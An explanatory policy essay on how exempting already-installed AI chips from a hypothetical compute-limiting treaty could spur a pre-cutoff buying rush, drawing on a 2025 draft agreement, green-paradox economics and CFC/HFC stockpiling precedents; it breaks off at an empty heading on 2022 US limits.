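# Exempting installed AI chips from a treaty, and the rush to build before the cutoff

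## What a cutoff date for AI chips would exempt

An international agreement to limit the computing power used for AI would have to deal with the chips and data centres that already exist. When lawmakers write a new rule, they often grandfather what already exists, which means exempting it wholly or partly. Under a grandfathering clause for AI chips, chips and data centres that had reached a defined stage of completion by a cutoff date would be exempt from some or all of the limit.

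Exempting chips that are already installed, known as grandfathering, makes a limit easier to accept because owners keep what they paid for. But if everything installed by 1 January is exempt, anyone who hears about the rule in October has three months to install more. Anticipatory stockpiling means buying or building more than planned, or earlier than planned, because of an expected limit. The notice period is the time between when people first expect the limit and the cutoff date. No treaty limiting AI chips is in force, so claims about such a rush are based on draft agreements, analogies with other goods, and arithmetic.

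### Chips, clusters and how to count them

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a chip specialised for training or running AI models. AI chips are fast because they do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Nvidia's data-centre processors are the best known, and Google's TPUs are another example. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so operators connect thousands of them into a cluster that works on one task.

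The installed base is all the AI accelerators in place and able to run at a given moment. It excludes the pipeline, which consists of chips on order, in a warehouse or on a ship, and half-built data centres. Drafters of a cutoff clause have to decide how to treat chips that are not yet installed on the cutoff date. A company can sign a purchase order in an afternoon, but getting the same chips delivered, powered and running takes far longer, so a clause that exempts "ordered" chips is much easier to exploit at the last minute than one that exempts working ones.

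A plain headcount of chips would mislead, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The usual fix is the H100-equivalent, which counts chips by their computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give it an exact value: 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They also express it as "total processing performance", with the formula

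TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. For the H100 the result is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Doing twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gives the same score.

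Memory matters as well as speed, because a model has to fit in the chips' memory. Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than operations per second, but they include both in their definition of a regulated cluster, which covers any set of chips that exceeds sixteen H100s in computing power or in memory (1,280 gigabytes). An owner of chips with the H100's speed and twice its memory would cross the memory threshold with the ninth chip, but would not cross the computing threshold until the seventeenth. If a treaty defines exemptions only in H100-equivalents of computing power, buyers can stock up on memory before the cutoff.

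### Owning, using and counting

"Existing chips are exempt" can mean three things. A treaty may let owners keep their chips, or let them use those chips for a purpose it otherwise restricts. It may also count the chips toward a party's allowance, which is the total that party may hold or run from then on. The allowance is calculated from a baseline, which is a measured past quantity.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents, the cutoff date is 1 January, and it can buy another 20,000 in either December or February. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the extra chips would cost roughly $625 million.

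If the treaty exempts only ownership, the company keeps the chips it has, but every chip, old or new, faces the same rules on use, so buying in December has no advantage over buying in February. If the treaty exempts use, chips installed by the cutoff may continue to do very large training runs while newer chips may not, which gives the company a reason to buy in December. An allowance based on holdings at the cutoff has a similar effect. The December purchase raises the company's ceiling from 100,000 chips to 120,000. Even if the treaty then cuts everyone to 80 percent of baseline, the company ends up with 96,000 chips instead of 80,000.

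The last two rewards differ in how long they last. A right to use particular chips ends when those chips wear out, typically after a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. But if an allowance lets the company replace worn-out chips up to its ceiling, the company benefits from one hurried purchase in December for as long as the treaty stands.

Letting owners keep their chips is harmless only while they can still buy more after the cutoff. If the treaty also bans or rations new chips, permission to keep the old ones is in effect an allowance, and buyers again have a reason to hurry because its size depends on how many chips they own at the cutoff.

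### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed text to test this on is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and uses most of the same numbers. Neither is a negotiating text, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

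The central limit falls on training. It counts the total arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into making a model:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.
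- Further training of a model that predates the agreement has its own cap, 10^23.

The chip rules are mainly there to make the training cap verifiable. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must find every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents, list it, and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. Clusters above that size may not exist anywhere else. Smaller sets may stay outside the system, provided nobody links them together. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

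Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, while monitors check that the chips do only permitted work, such as running old models. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If the monitors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the operator has to switch those chips off.

The draft exempts only the ownership of chips. Chips made before the agreement get no extra rights of use, and no party has an allowance. Production continues under tracking, and sales between parties are presumed approved. The draft has no cutoff date for chips. The company with 20,000 extra chips in December could keep them but could not use them to train anything above the cap.

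That mostly solves the problem of a rush, but a few other provisions would still give someone a reason to buy early. The drafters don't say this; it is an inference from buyers' incentives.

The biggest exemption is for models trained before the treaty enters into force, including ones far above the cap. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and judged it infeasible to stop people using those whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already public. So the draft does have a cutoff date, and it applies to training runs. A developer gains by finishing a big run before that date, and extra chips shorten the run. By the draft's arithmetic, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. At that rate, a run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days, or about ten with 120,000 H100-equivalents.

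Chip supply after the treaty enters into force is another weak point. Factories where tracking is not yet in place must stop making AI chips until it is, which could cause a shortage in the first months. The coalition's Executive Council may also limit total annual production to a level that allows for replacing aging chips and "modest expansion". Replacement presumably means replacing what a party already has, so a party with more chips could in effect get a larger allowance of new ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains no such production limit.

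Sales to states outside the agreement carry a presumption of denial, so a government that doubts it will join has an even stronger reason to stock up before the agreement takes effect. Both versions of the agreement also restrict research into better chips, so a chip bought just before then would go out of date more slowly than chips do now.

Scher and colleagues worry that a party could stockpile chips and then withdraw from the treaty, and they justify the optional production limit as a way to prevent this. They do not discuss a buying rush before the treaty enters into force in the articles on training, chips and production, their notes on those articles, or the staged plan for reaching the treaty.

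The omission matters more because the plan proceeds in stages, which would give companies advance warning of the agreement. It begins with a joint US-Chinese declaration, followed by confidential yearly disclosures that include the location and capacity of data centres, then negotiations over the training ban, and finally the agreement itself. The plan sets no dates, but the notice period could easily run to years. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI companies aware of the coming agreement can install security measures ahead of time. Those companies could also use the notice to order a very large number of chips before the cutoff.

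### The case for sparing existing chips, and the case against

The simplest argument for an exemption is that owners have already paid for their chips. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost over $3 billion, not including the building or the power supply. A government that seized them might have to compensate the owners. Scher and colleagues point out that the US constitution allows the state to take private property for public purposes only with appropriate compensation.

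Owners who can keep their chips also have less reason to fight the treaty or hide what they have, and a state that can go on using AI under supervision has a reason to join. People already rely on chatbots and other tools that run on these chips, and Scher and colleagues see no good reason to shut those tools down if monitors can confirm that nobody is using the same hardware for banned training.

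All three arguments are strong for a chip that has been running for two years but much weaker for one that arrived last week. A buyer who knew the limit was coming knowingly took a risk, and shutting down a chip that has no customers yet disrupts no one's service. Only the argument from consent keeps some force, since a recent buyer can lobby as hard as an earlier one. So the reasons for grandfathering don't by themselves support a cutoff on the day of signature. They better support a date before the limit became widely expected.

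Any exemption increases the risk of breakout, in which a party abandons the agreement and races to build superintelligence before others can stop it. A government could return the exempted chips to training. Scher and colleagues concede that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter warning that comes with keeping chips because they expect verification, and the will to enforce it, to be enough. That is a political judgement, and a reader who doubts it has good reason to want fewer chips to remain.

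Some older arms treaties did not exempt existing weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

An exemption can also reward building shortly before the cutoff, as in the cases above, and it can preserve the lead of whoever holds the most chips on that date, which a state that is behind will resist. A drafter can fix the first problem more easily because it depends heavily on what the clause exempts.

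### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are discussing limits on AI, but none has agreed to limit chips. In mid-September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, according to Hsiao (2026), *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable US-Chinese limit might be out of reach. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as reported by Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, just after Washington had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Britain wants a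 G20 deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The most concrete proposal came from OpenAI's leaders and would limit what models can do. On 30 November they proposed shared ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first ceiling should be or who would check it, as noted by Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

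None of these proposals contains a cutoff date for chips. But a notice period starts when buyers begin to expect a limit, which can be long before anyone signs one. A company planning its orders for 2027 can take news of a possible limit into account.

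## Judging whether an announced limit would bring purchases forward

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for almost two decades. The green paradox is the claim that announcing a future limit on a pollutant can raise its use before the limit starts. Economists first made this argument about companies that own oil and coal. Part of it also applies to companies that buy AI chips, but the effect of an exemption is different.

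### How a future limit speeds up oil sales

The theory starts from a 1931 model by the economist Harold Hotelling. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now and earn interest on the profit, or leave it in the ground to sell later. Waiting makes sense only if the profit per barrel grows at least as fast as money in the bank. If owners expect it to grow more slowly, they sell more now, and the extra oil pushes today's price down until waiting is as attractive as selling.

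Suppose oil owners have 95 barrels in total, two years to sell them, and no extraction costs. The interest rate is 10 percent. In each year the price is $100 minus $1 for every barrel sold that year. With no policy, the owners sell 50 barrels in the first year at $50 and 45 in the second at $55. They have no reason to change this, since $55 next year is worth 55 ÷ 1.10 = $50 today.

Now the government announces a tax of $21 a barrel, starting in the second year. If the owners stuck to their plan, they would keep only $34 a barrel in that year, which is worth about $31 today. So they move sales forward until the two years are equally profitable again, at 60 barrels in the first year and 35 in the second. The first-year price falls to $40. In the second year buyers pay $65 and owners keep $44, which is worth $40 today. First-year oil use rises by a fifth, and the total is still 95 barrels.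 A cap of 35 barrels in the second year would lead to the same sales, because the owners would have to sell the other 60 in the first year or never.

Hans-Werner Sinn, the economist who named the green paradox, gave a general rule in the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy* (2015). It uses the "price wedge", the amount by which a policy would lower the price sellers receive if they didn't change their plans. Sellers bring sales forward if the discounted wedge grows over time, delay them if it shrinks, and change nothing if it stays constant. In the example, sales move forward because the tax is announced before it takes effect, which makes the wedge zero in the first year and $21 in the second. A tax of $10 in the first year and $11 in the second would take the same discounted amount from every barrel, so owners would still sell 50 and then 45. A $21 tax in the first year alone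 would cut first-year sales to 39.

The rush can start as soon as the limit is announced. Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf (2008), in *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity*, modelled a cap on carbon emissions announced in advance, and found that energy use jumps on the day of the announcement. Owners can't sell as much fuel under the cap, so they spread the excess over all the years when the cap doesn't bind, including those before it starts. If some fuels are cleaner than others, it also makes sense to burn the dirtier ones first and save the cleaner ones for the capped years.

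This all assumes that owners would eventually sell all their reserves. If extraction becomes too expensive before the reserves run out, a tax can leave some fuel in the ground permanently, as Sinn acknowledges. He nevertheless thinks the paradox has already happened, and that decades of green politics frightened owners into selling early. He points out that oil in April 2015 cost about the same after inflation as it did just before the price jump of May 1979. But this comparison is weak evidence, because many other things affected oil prices over those 36 years.

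### A rush without a scarce resource

Hotelling's argument doesn't apply directly to AI chips, because they are manufactured and selling one today doesn't leave one fewer to sell in 2028. But *Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010) showed that announcing a climate policy early can raise emissions even when fuel never runs out.

In the model, fossil fuel has a constant cost and an unlimited supply. When the government announces a carbon tax that will start on a future date, households realise that energy will then cost more and the economy will produce less. They would rather cut back a little now than face a sudden drop later, so they spend less and save more. Their savings pay for additional machines and buildings, which need energy to run. Until the tax starts, that energy is still cheap, so the country burns more fossil fuel than it would have without the announcement.

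The result holds only if the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, multiplied by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, is less than 1. The elasticity measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If capital's share were a third, the elasticity would have to be above 3 to break the result, and it is usually below 1. Smulders and colleagues also found that the effect still occurs when nobody knows the starting date. Households that see a constant chance of the tax arriving still save more, though they cut their spending less than they would if the tax were already in force.

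This result is about a simplified economy and doesn't include an estimate of how large the effect would be. But the motive carries over to chips. People build up durable equipment before a limit because it will still be useful afterwards. Whether an AI chip would still be useful after a treaty takes effect depends on what the treaty exempts.

### What happened in coal and oil markets

The US Acid Rain Program, which capped sulfur dioxide from power plants, let economists look for the paradox in real data. President George H. W. Bush signed the program into law in November 1990 and it took effect in January 1995, so coal mines had four years to sell more before the cap. The first phase covered 263 generating units with high emissions.

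*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) used monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994 to compare plants in the first phase with other plants in the same states. Many of the other plants already had to meet stricter federal limits. If the theory was right, coal should have become cheaper after the announcement, and the first-phase plants should have burned more of it, especially the high-sulfur kind.

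Coal on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract, was 9 percent cheaper in 1990–1992 than in the three years before. The price penalty for high-sulfur coal grew by about 40 percent. But the first-phase plants as a group didn't buy more coal than the comparison plants. The exception was plants that got over 40 percent of their coal on the spot market, whose purchases rose by roughly 14 to 17 percent relative to other first-phase plants. The first-phase plants didn't switch to dirtier coal either. By 1991 they were already buying cleaner coal on the spot market, apparently to prepare for the cap.

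The evidence on quantities is stronger than the evidence on prices. Di Maria and colleagues had no comparison group for prices, so they could only compare them before and after the announcement. They link a fall of 14 cents per million Btu (a unit of heat) to the announcement, but the price had already dropped by about 19 cents between 1988 and 1989. Some of that earlier drop may have been an early reaction, since Bush proposed the program in the summer of 1989, but it shows how much coal prices moved anyway.

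The plants' weak response has ordinary explanations. Long-term coal contracts lasted about ten years on average. Many plants were already running close to full capacity, and four years of cheap coal wouldn't justify expanding an old plant. A rush for chips would face a similar limit, because a company can't install more chips than it has power and floor space for.

A more recent study avoids the problem of a single before-and-after comparison. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, looked at the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions. It passed the House of Representatives but never became law. While Congress debated it, people could bet on the outcome through a contract that paid $1 if the United States set up a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. The contract's price in cents was therefore an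 estimate of the percentage chance that this would happen, and it peaked at 57.

Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in those odds with daily changes in the price of oil futures, which are contracts for oil delivered up to 24 months later, adjusting for movements in the stock market. They estimated that going from no chance of a law to certainty would have lowered oil futures prices by 3.4 percent. For the 26 days when the odds moved by at least five points, the estimate was 7.1 percent. Using an older estimate that a 1 percent drop in price raises oil consumption by 0.6 percent in the long run, they calculated that passing the bill would have increased world oil use by about 2 percent before its limits took effect. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 2 to 4 percent.

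Copper and aluminium prices, which also depend on economic growth, didn't respond to the odds, so fears that the law would hurt the economy probably don't explain the lower oil prices. Oil prices also didn't move in advance of the next day's change in the odds, as one would expect if traders were reacting to news. The price effect looks real, but the extra consumption was calculated, not directly observed.

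The talks themselves seem to matter too. Norman and Schlenker estimate that the debate over Waxman-Markey led the world to burn roughly one extra day's worth of oil, even though the bill failed. They also found that oil prices were about 0.8 percent lower in months when US newspaper coverage of international climate negotiations was one standard deviation above average, though this is only a correlation.

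The evidence on stored fuel is especially relevant to chips. US oil inventories tended to fall when the bill's odds rose. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017) found that coal futures rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in 2010, apparently because companies began to store more coal. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions before the collapse. Norman and Schlenker warn that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened in the same week, which makes the price movement harder to interpret. Still, both studies are consistent with companies storing less fuel when they expect a limit, because the limit will make the fuel less valuable. An exemption would make AI chips more valuable after the limit, so companies would have an incentive to hold more of them.

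### Why investors might hold back

A future limit also discourages new construction. A coal plant takes decades to pay for itself, and if a carbon price takes effect halfway through, the owner is left with a stranded asset, one that can no longer earn back its cost. Economists call the resulting fall in investment the divestment effect.

Nico Bauer of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues simulated both effects together. They used two energy-economy models, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies*. UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal* (2018) gives the main numbers. The researchers tested carbon prices that reached between $25 and $300 a ton by 2050, with various delays before they began. In the simulations, investors started to abandon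 coal power ten years before the carbon price arrived, which lowered emissions in the meantime by 5 to 20 percent.

The green paradox appeared in the simulated oil market, but it was much smaller than the fall in coal use. A carbon price of $20 a ton doubles the cost of using coal, while oil is far less sensitive. Emissions rose before the policy took effect only when the carbon price was very low and started very late, for example after 2050. These results come from simulations that assume investors believe the announcement.

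Kellogg reached a similar conclusion about oil, using a model in which producers have to keep paying for new wells. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *The End of Oil*, the fall in drilling outweighs the rush to sell when the model uses the best-supported inputs. But the result depends heavily on how far demand eventually falls. Norman and Schlenker point out that if 15 percent of oil demand remains after 75 years, producers in Kellogg's model extract nearly all the oil anyway. Using company accounts, Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) estimate that climate policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019.

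These findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who already owns a cheap source of oil gains by selling before the limit, while someone who pays for a new well or power plant could lose money if the limit arrives too soon. Buying an AI chip is a new investment, so the natural guess is that an expected limit would discourage it.

Chips have shorter lives than power plants. A chip that pays for itself in three years is a reasonable purchase even if a limit is coming in ten, so fear of a limit would deter chip buyers only once the limit was fairly close. It would deter investment in data-centre buildings and power supplies earlier, because they take longer to pay off.

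### The buyer's rule

The buyer of an AI chip may gain from a limit that makes chips scarce and exempts existing ones, whereas the owner of an oil deposit is a seller and loses when a limit makes oil harder to sell.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, about the price of an H100 in 2025, and will bring in $12,000 a year for three years, after running costs and in today's money. The total is $36,000, which leaves a profit of $6,000. If there is a 30 percent chance that a treaty will shut the chip down after one year, the buyer's expected income falls by 0.3 × $24,000 = $7,200. The expected profit becomes a loss of $1,200, so a sensible company doesn't buy the chip.

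Now suppose that the treaty exempts this chip but bans new ones, and that the shortage doubles what the chip earns in its second and third years. The 30 percent chance of a treaty now adds $7,200 to the expected profit, raising it to $13,200. With the same odds and date as before, the exemption alone makes a possible treaty a reason to build more instead of a reason not to build.

Many companies would buy chips anyway, and for them the decision is about timing. Suppose a company plans to buy a chip a few months after the cutoff date. It should buy before the cutoff instead if

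p × V > C.

Here p is the chance that a limit arrives and exempts the chip, V is the value that exempt status would add, and C is the cost of holding the chip earlier than planned. C includes interest and obsolescence, since a chip bought later would be better or cheaper. If interest and obsolescence together come to 40 percent of the chip's price per year, buying a $30,000 chip six months early costs 30,000 × 0.40 × 0.5 = $6,000. With a 20 percent chance of an exempting limit, buying early is worthwhile only if V is more than 6,000 ÷ 0.20 = $30,000. The limit would have to make the chip worth roughly twice what the company paid for it. A mild limit wouldn't do that, but a ban on new chips might.

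The same numbers show how far ahead a company would move its purchases. Holding the chip costs $1,000 a month, so the company will buy up to p × V ÷ 1,000 months early:

| Chance of an exempting limit | If exemption adds $10,000 | If exemption adds $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 month | 3 months |
| 20 percent | 2 months | 6 months |
| 50 percent | 5 months | 15 months |

Whether a company buys early depends on how likely the treaty seems when the company has to commit. That likelihood will usually be lower if chips must be running by the cutoff, because the company then has to decide months earlier, while the treaty is still in doubt.

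The $6,000 also assumes that the chip sits idle for those six months. If it earns $4,000 in that time, buying early costs only $2,000, and exemption only has to add more than $10,000. A company with paying work for every chip it can get would lose almost nothing by buying early. But it is probably already buying as fast as it can, so the announcement might not change its purchases much.

Buyers may also doubt whether the exemption will cover them. Let p now be the chance of any limit, e the chance that it exempts the chip, and L the loss if it doesn't. The rule becomes

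p × [e × V − (1 − e) × L] > C.

With the same 20 percent chance of a limit and $6,000 holding cost, a buyer might also face a $15,000 loss in value on a chip that fails to qualify. If the buyer thinks there is an even chance of qualifying, exemption must add more than $75,000 to the chip's value to justify buying early, compared with $30,000 when exemption is guaranteed. With no chance of exemption, buying early never pays. Drafters can therefore weaken a rush by making late purchases unlikely to qualify, without taking anything away from owners who bought long before.

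V also depends on how many chips others stockpile. If many companies stockpile, there will be more exempt chips after the cutoff and each will be worth less, so a commercial rush partly limits itself. But a state that fears falling behind a rival may want more exempt chips because the rival is buying them, and it may not care much about interest or obsolescence.

A rush to buy chips before a limit should raise their price, because factories can't expand quickly to meet the extra demand. This is the opposite of the green paradox, in which oil gets cheaper before a limit because sellers are in a hurry. Chip makers might even delay new factories if they expected to lose sales later, much as Bauer's simulated investors gave up on coal plants.

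### The closest precedent: trucks

Truck buyers faced a similar choice before 2007, when the United States introduced stricter emission standards for new heavy trucks. They had a reason to buy one of the old models first. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, found that sales spiked just before the standards took effect and then slumped by the same amount. Buyers had moved their purchases forward without buying more trucks overall.

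Not everyone agrees that truck buyers rushed to purchase before new standards took effect. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared monthly figures for heavy trucks with those for cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. It found some significant effects, but concluded that the sales and production data generally don't support the idea of a rush. So the truck evidence makes early buying plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

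Truck buyers also had less to gain from buying early than chip buyers might. Anyone who missed the deadline could still buy a cleaner truck, so buying early saved little more than the cleaner model's added cost. If a treaty banned new AI chips, anyone who missed the cutoff could not buy them at all, so the value of an exempt chip would not be limited in this way.

Owners of exempt equipment also tend to keep it for longer. Di Maria and colleagues note that when the Clean Air Act set strict standards for new US power plants in the 1970s, owners extended the lives of their old boilers and emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. Owners of exempt chips would have the same reason to keep them running past the usual replacement age. And if no one could buy new chips after the cutoff, no later slump in sales would offset the rush, so every additional chip installed before then would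 add to the exempt total.

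## Learning from purchases of CFCs and HFCs before limits began

Refrigerant gases are a closer precedent than trucks for a treaty that bans or rations new chips, because governments restricted new supply and left existing stock legal to use. Buyers knew about the limits months or years ahead.

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, so a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, set deadlines for cutting their production. HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) replaced CFCs in many uses. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the European Union and the United States later limited them.

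All of these limits applied to new supply. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained that "consumption" in its rules meant production plus imports minus exports, not use. Producing CFCs became illegal in January 1996, apart from exceptions such as essential uses and exports to developing countries, but anyone could go on using CFCs indefinitely if a company had legally made or imported them before then.

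### CFCs before 1996

American companies had two to three years' notice of the final deadline for phasing out CFCs. In July 1992, EPA told producers to phase them out by January 2000. That November, the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved the deadline to the end of 1995, and the agency announced the same change in December 1993, according to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*.

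Companies couldn't stockpile without limit, because production was already shrinking. In 1994 and 1995 producers could make only a quarter of what they had made in 1986 (Lieberman 2010, *The High Cost of Cool*). Any gas one user stockpiled came out of that reduced supply and left less for other users.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*, many users were stockpiling CFCs in 1994, and the price of Freon, a CFC refrigerant, had risen from less than $1 a pound to $20 or more since the 1987 treaty. DuPont had planned to stop making CFCs at the end of 1994, but the Clinton administration persuaded it to continue for another year. The government wanted more made before the cutoff to head off shortages, because about 90 million American cars would still have CFC air conditioners afterward.

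Stockpiling explains only part of the price rise, because a federal tax and the production cuts would have raised the price even if nobody had hoarded. The tax, $4.35 a pound, made up nearly half the price of legal CFCs, according to *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*, an article in *Chemical and Engineering News*. That implies a price of around $9, far below the newspaper's $20, though by either figure the price rose many times over. The two figures may differ because one is a wholesale price and the other retail.

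The size of the stockpile is uncertain. *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney 1999) describes an attempt, in a study for EPA, to add up the supply of the CFC used in car air conditioners, including illegal imports and the stocks of manufacturers, packagers, retailers and recyclers. The high estimate for the start of 1998 was more than double the low one. Estimated demand was 27 million pounds a year, 83 percent of it for vehicles. Smugglers had brought in 15 to 30 million pounds in 1994 and 1995, or 7 to 13 months of that demand, and about half as much over the next two years.

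These figures suggest that the stockpile was large, though they don't give its total size. At half the earlier rate, smuggling would have supplied about 4 to 8 million pounds a year in 1996 and 1997. Recycling companies reclaimed 1.7 million pounds of CFC-12 in 2000, according to EPA's *ODS Refrigerant Reclamation Totals by Year* (2017). If demand was already 27 million pounds and reclamation was similar to that in 2000, roughly 18 to 22 million pounds a year must have come from legal stocks and from gas that repair shops recycled themselves.

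Some of the stock lasted for years. In May 2000, a manager at the refrigerant supplier National Refrigerants still expected enough CFCs for everyone who needed them (Powell, 2000, *Are there enough refrigerant supplies to go around?*). He expected plenty of R-11, a CFC common in the cooling systems of large buildings, for as long as the equipment lasted. He had a commercial reason to sound reassuring, but a Canadian government study, *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (Shapiro & Associates, 1998), also found no general shortage. It warned that vehicle air conditioning might run short of CFCs within months, while other sectors would have more than they needed and would eventually have to destroy some.

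Makers of new equipment switched faster than owners of old equipment. By the 1994 model year most new cars used an HFC, and electronics firms had stopped using CFC solvents. But owners had converted or replaced only about a quarter of the 80,000 large air conditioners in American buildings, according to the Los Angeles Times. A legal stockpile made waiting easier, though the cost of conversion was also a reason to delay.

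### Europe's HFC imports in 2014

The European record is much better. The EU adopted its HFC regulation on 16 April 2014, and from January 2015 companies needed a quota to put new bulk HFCs on the market. The regulation measures quotas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a gas with twice the warming effect uses twice as much quota per tonne. The total quota for 2015 was 183.1 million tonnes.

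According to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2017* (2017), bulk imports of HFCs rose 88 percent, from 65,301 tonnes in 2013 to 122,781 in 2014, then fell 42 percent to 71,098 in 2015. In carbon dioxide equivalent, imports went from 136.4 million tonnes to 260.9 million and back to 148.5 million. They had stayed between 121 and 145 million tonnes in each of the four years before the jump, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain it. The agency attributes it to stockpiling before the quotas. Production inside the EU fell by about 15 percent in 2014, so the rush depended entirely on foreign suppliers.

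Buyers rushed to buy HFCs in 2014 even though the extra gas couldn't increase their quotas. The agency gives 2009–2012 as the baseline period and describes companies that sold no bulk HFCs in those years as new entrants. A note in the same document says that sales in 2014 determined the 2015 quotas, but this doesn't match the figures. Average sales in 2009–2012 were 181 million tonnes, almost the same as the 2015 total of 183.1 million, whereas sales in 2014 were 279.4 million. So a company that bought more in 2014 gained only the gas itself, and that was enough to cause a rush. Basing quotas on sales from earlier years removes one reward for buying early, but buyers still gain if existing stock is exempt and new supply is scarce.

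The extra imports covered about eight months of the new quota:

(260.9 − 136.4) ÷ 183.1 × 12 = 8.2 months.

This slightly overstates the stockpile, because exports also rose and European production fell. Supply rose by 103.5 million tonnes, or about seven months of quota, after adding production and imports and subtracting exports and gas that companies destroyed or turned into other chemicals.

The exemption covered only gas that importers had put on the market before 1 January 2015. Any stock they sold later counted against their quotas. This gave them a reason to sell to distributors and other customers before the deadline, and they seem to have done so. Recorded bulk sales rose by about 110 million tonnes in 2014, roughly as much as the net increase in supply, although a change in reporting rules makes the comparison with 2013 imperfect. A chip treaty that exempted anything sold by the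 cutoff would likewise encourage companies to rush sales through just before it.

The stockpile probably lasted more than two years. Net supply was 163.5 million tonnes in 2013, 147.1 million in 2015 and 141.7 million in 2016. If Europe needed as much new gas in 2015 and 2016 as in 2013, users drew about 38 million tonnes from storage over the two years, a little more than a third of the extra 103.5 million. Even more was left if they needed less because they were switching to other gases.

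HFC prices in Europe didn't rise as much as many experts had predicted, probably because of the stockpile, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs*. A commercial rush for chips would partly limit itself in the same way, because the more chips buyers stockpiled, the less prices would rise after the cutoff and the less buyers would gain from stockpiling.

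Stockpiling may also have made the first quota look easier to meet than it was. Companies used 8 percent less than the total quota in 2015. Cooling Post's *Europe within phase-down quota in 2015* reports that a Honeywell manager attributed this to gas stored in late 2014 and denied that companies were switching to less harmful gases. Honeywell had an interest in the matter as a refrigerant producer, and it also claimed that smugglers had brought in over 10 million tonnes. The European Environment Agency's explanation is that new entrants held much of the unused quota. Some companies did switch, as supply of HFC-1234yf, a substitute with very little warming effect, rose from 826 tonnes in 2014 to 5,145 in 2016.

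The regulation also led importers to stockpile permits. From 2017, importers of air conditioners and similar equipment already filled with HFCs needed authorisations, which they could get from companies with quotas. Authorisations did not expire, unlike unused quota, which expired at the end of the year. By the end of 2016, equipment importers had collected enough authorisations to cover about two years of imports, equal to 22 percent of the total quota for 2017. Chip allowances that never expired would give companies a similar reason to collect them early.

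### The US limits of 2022

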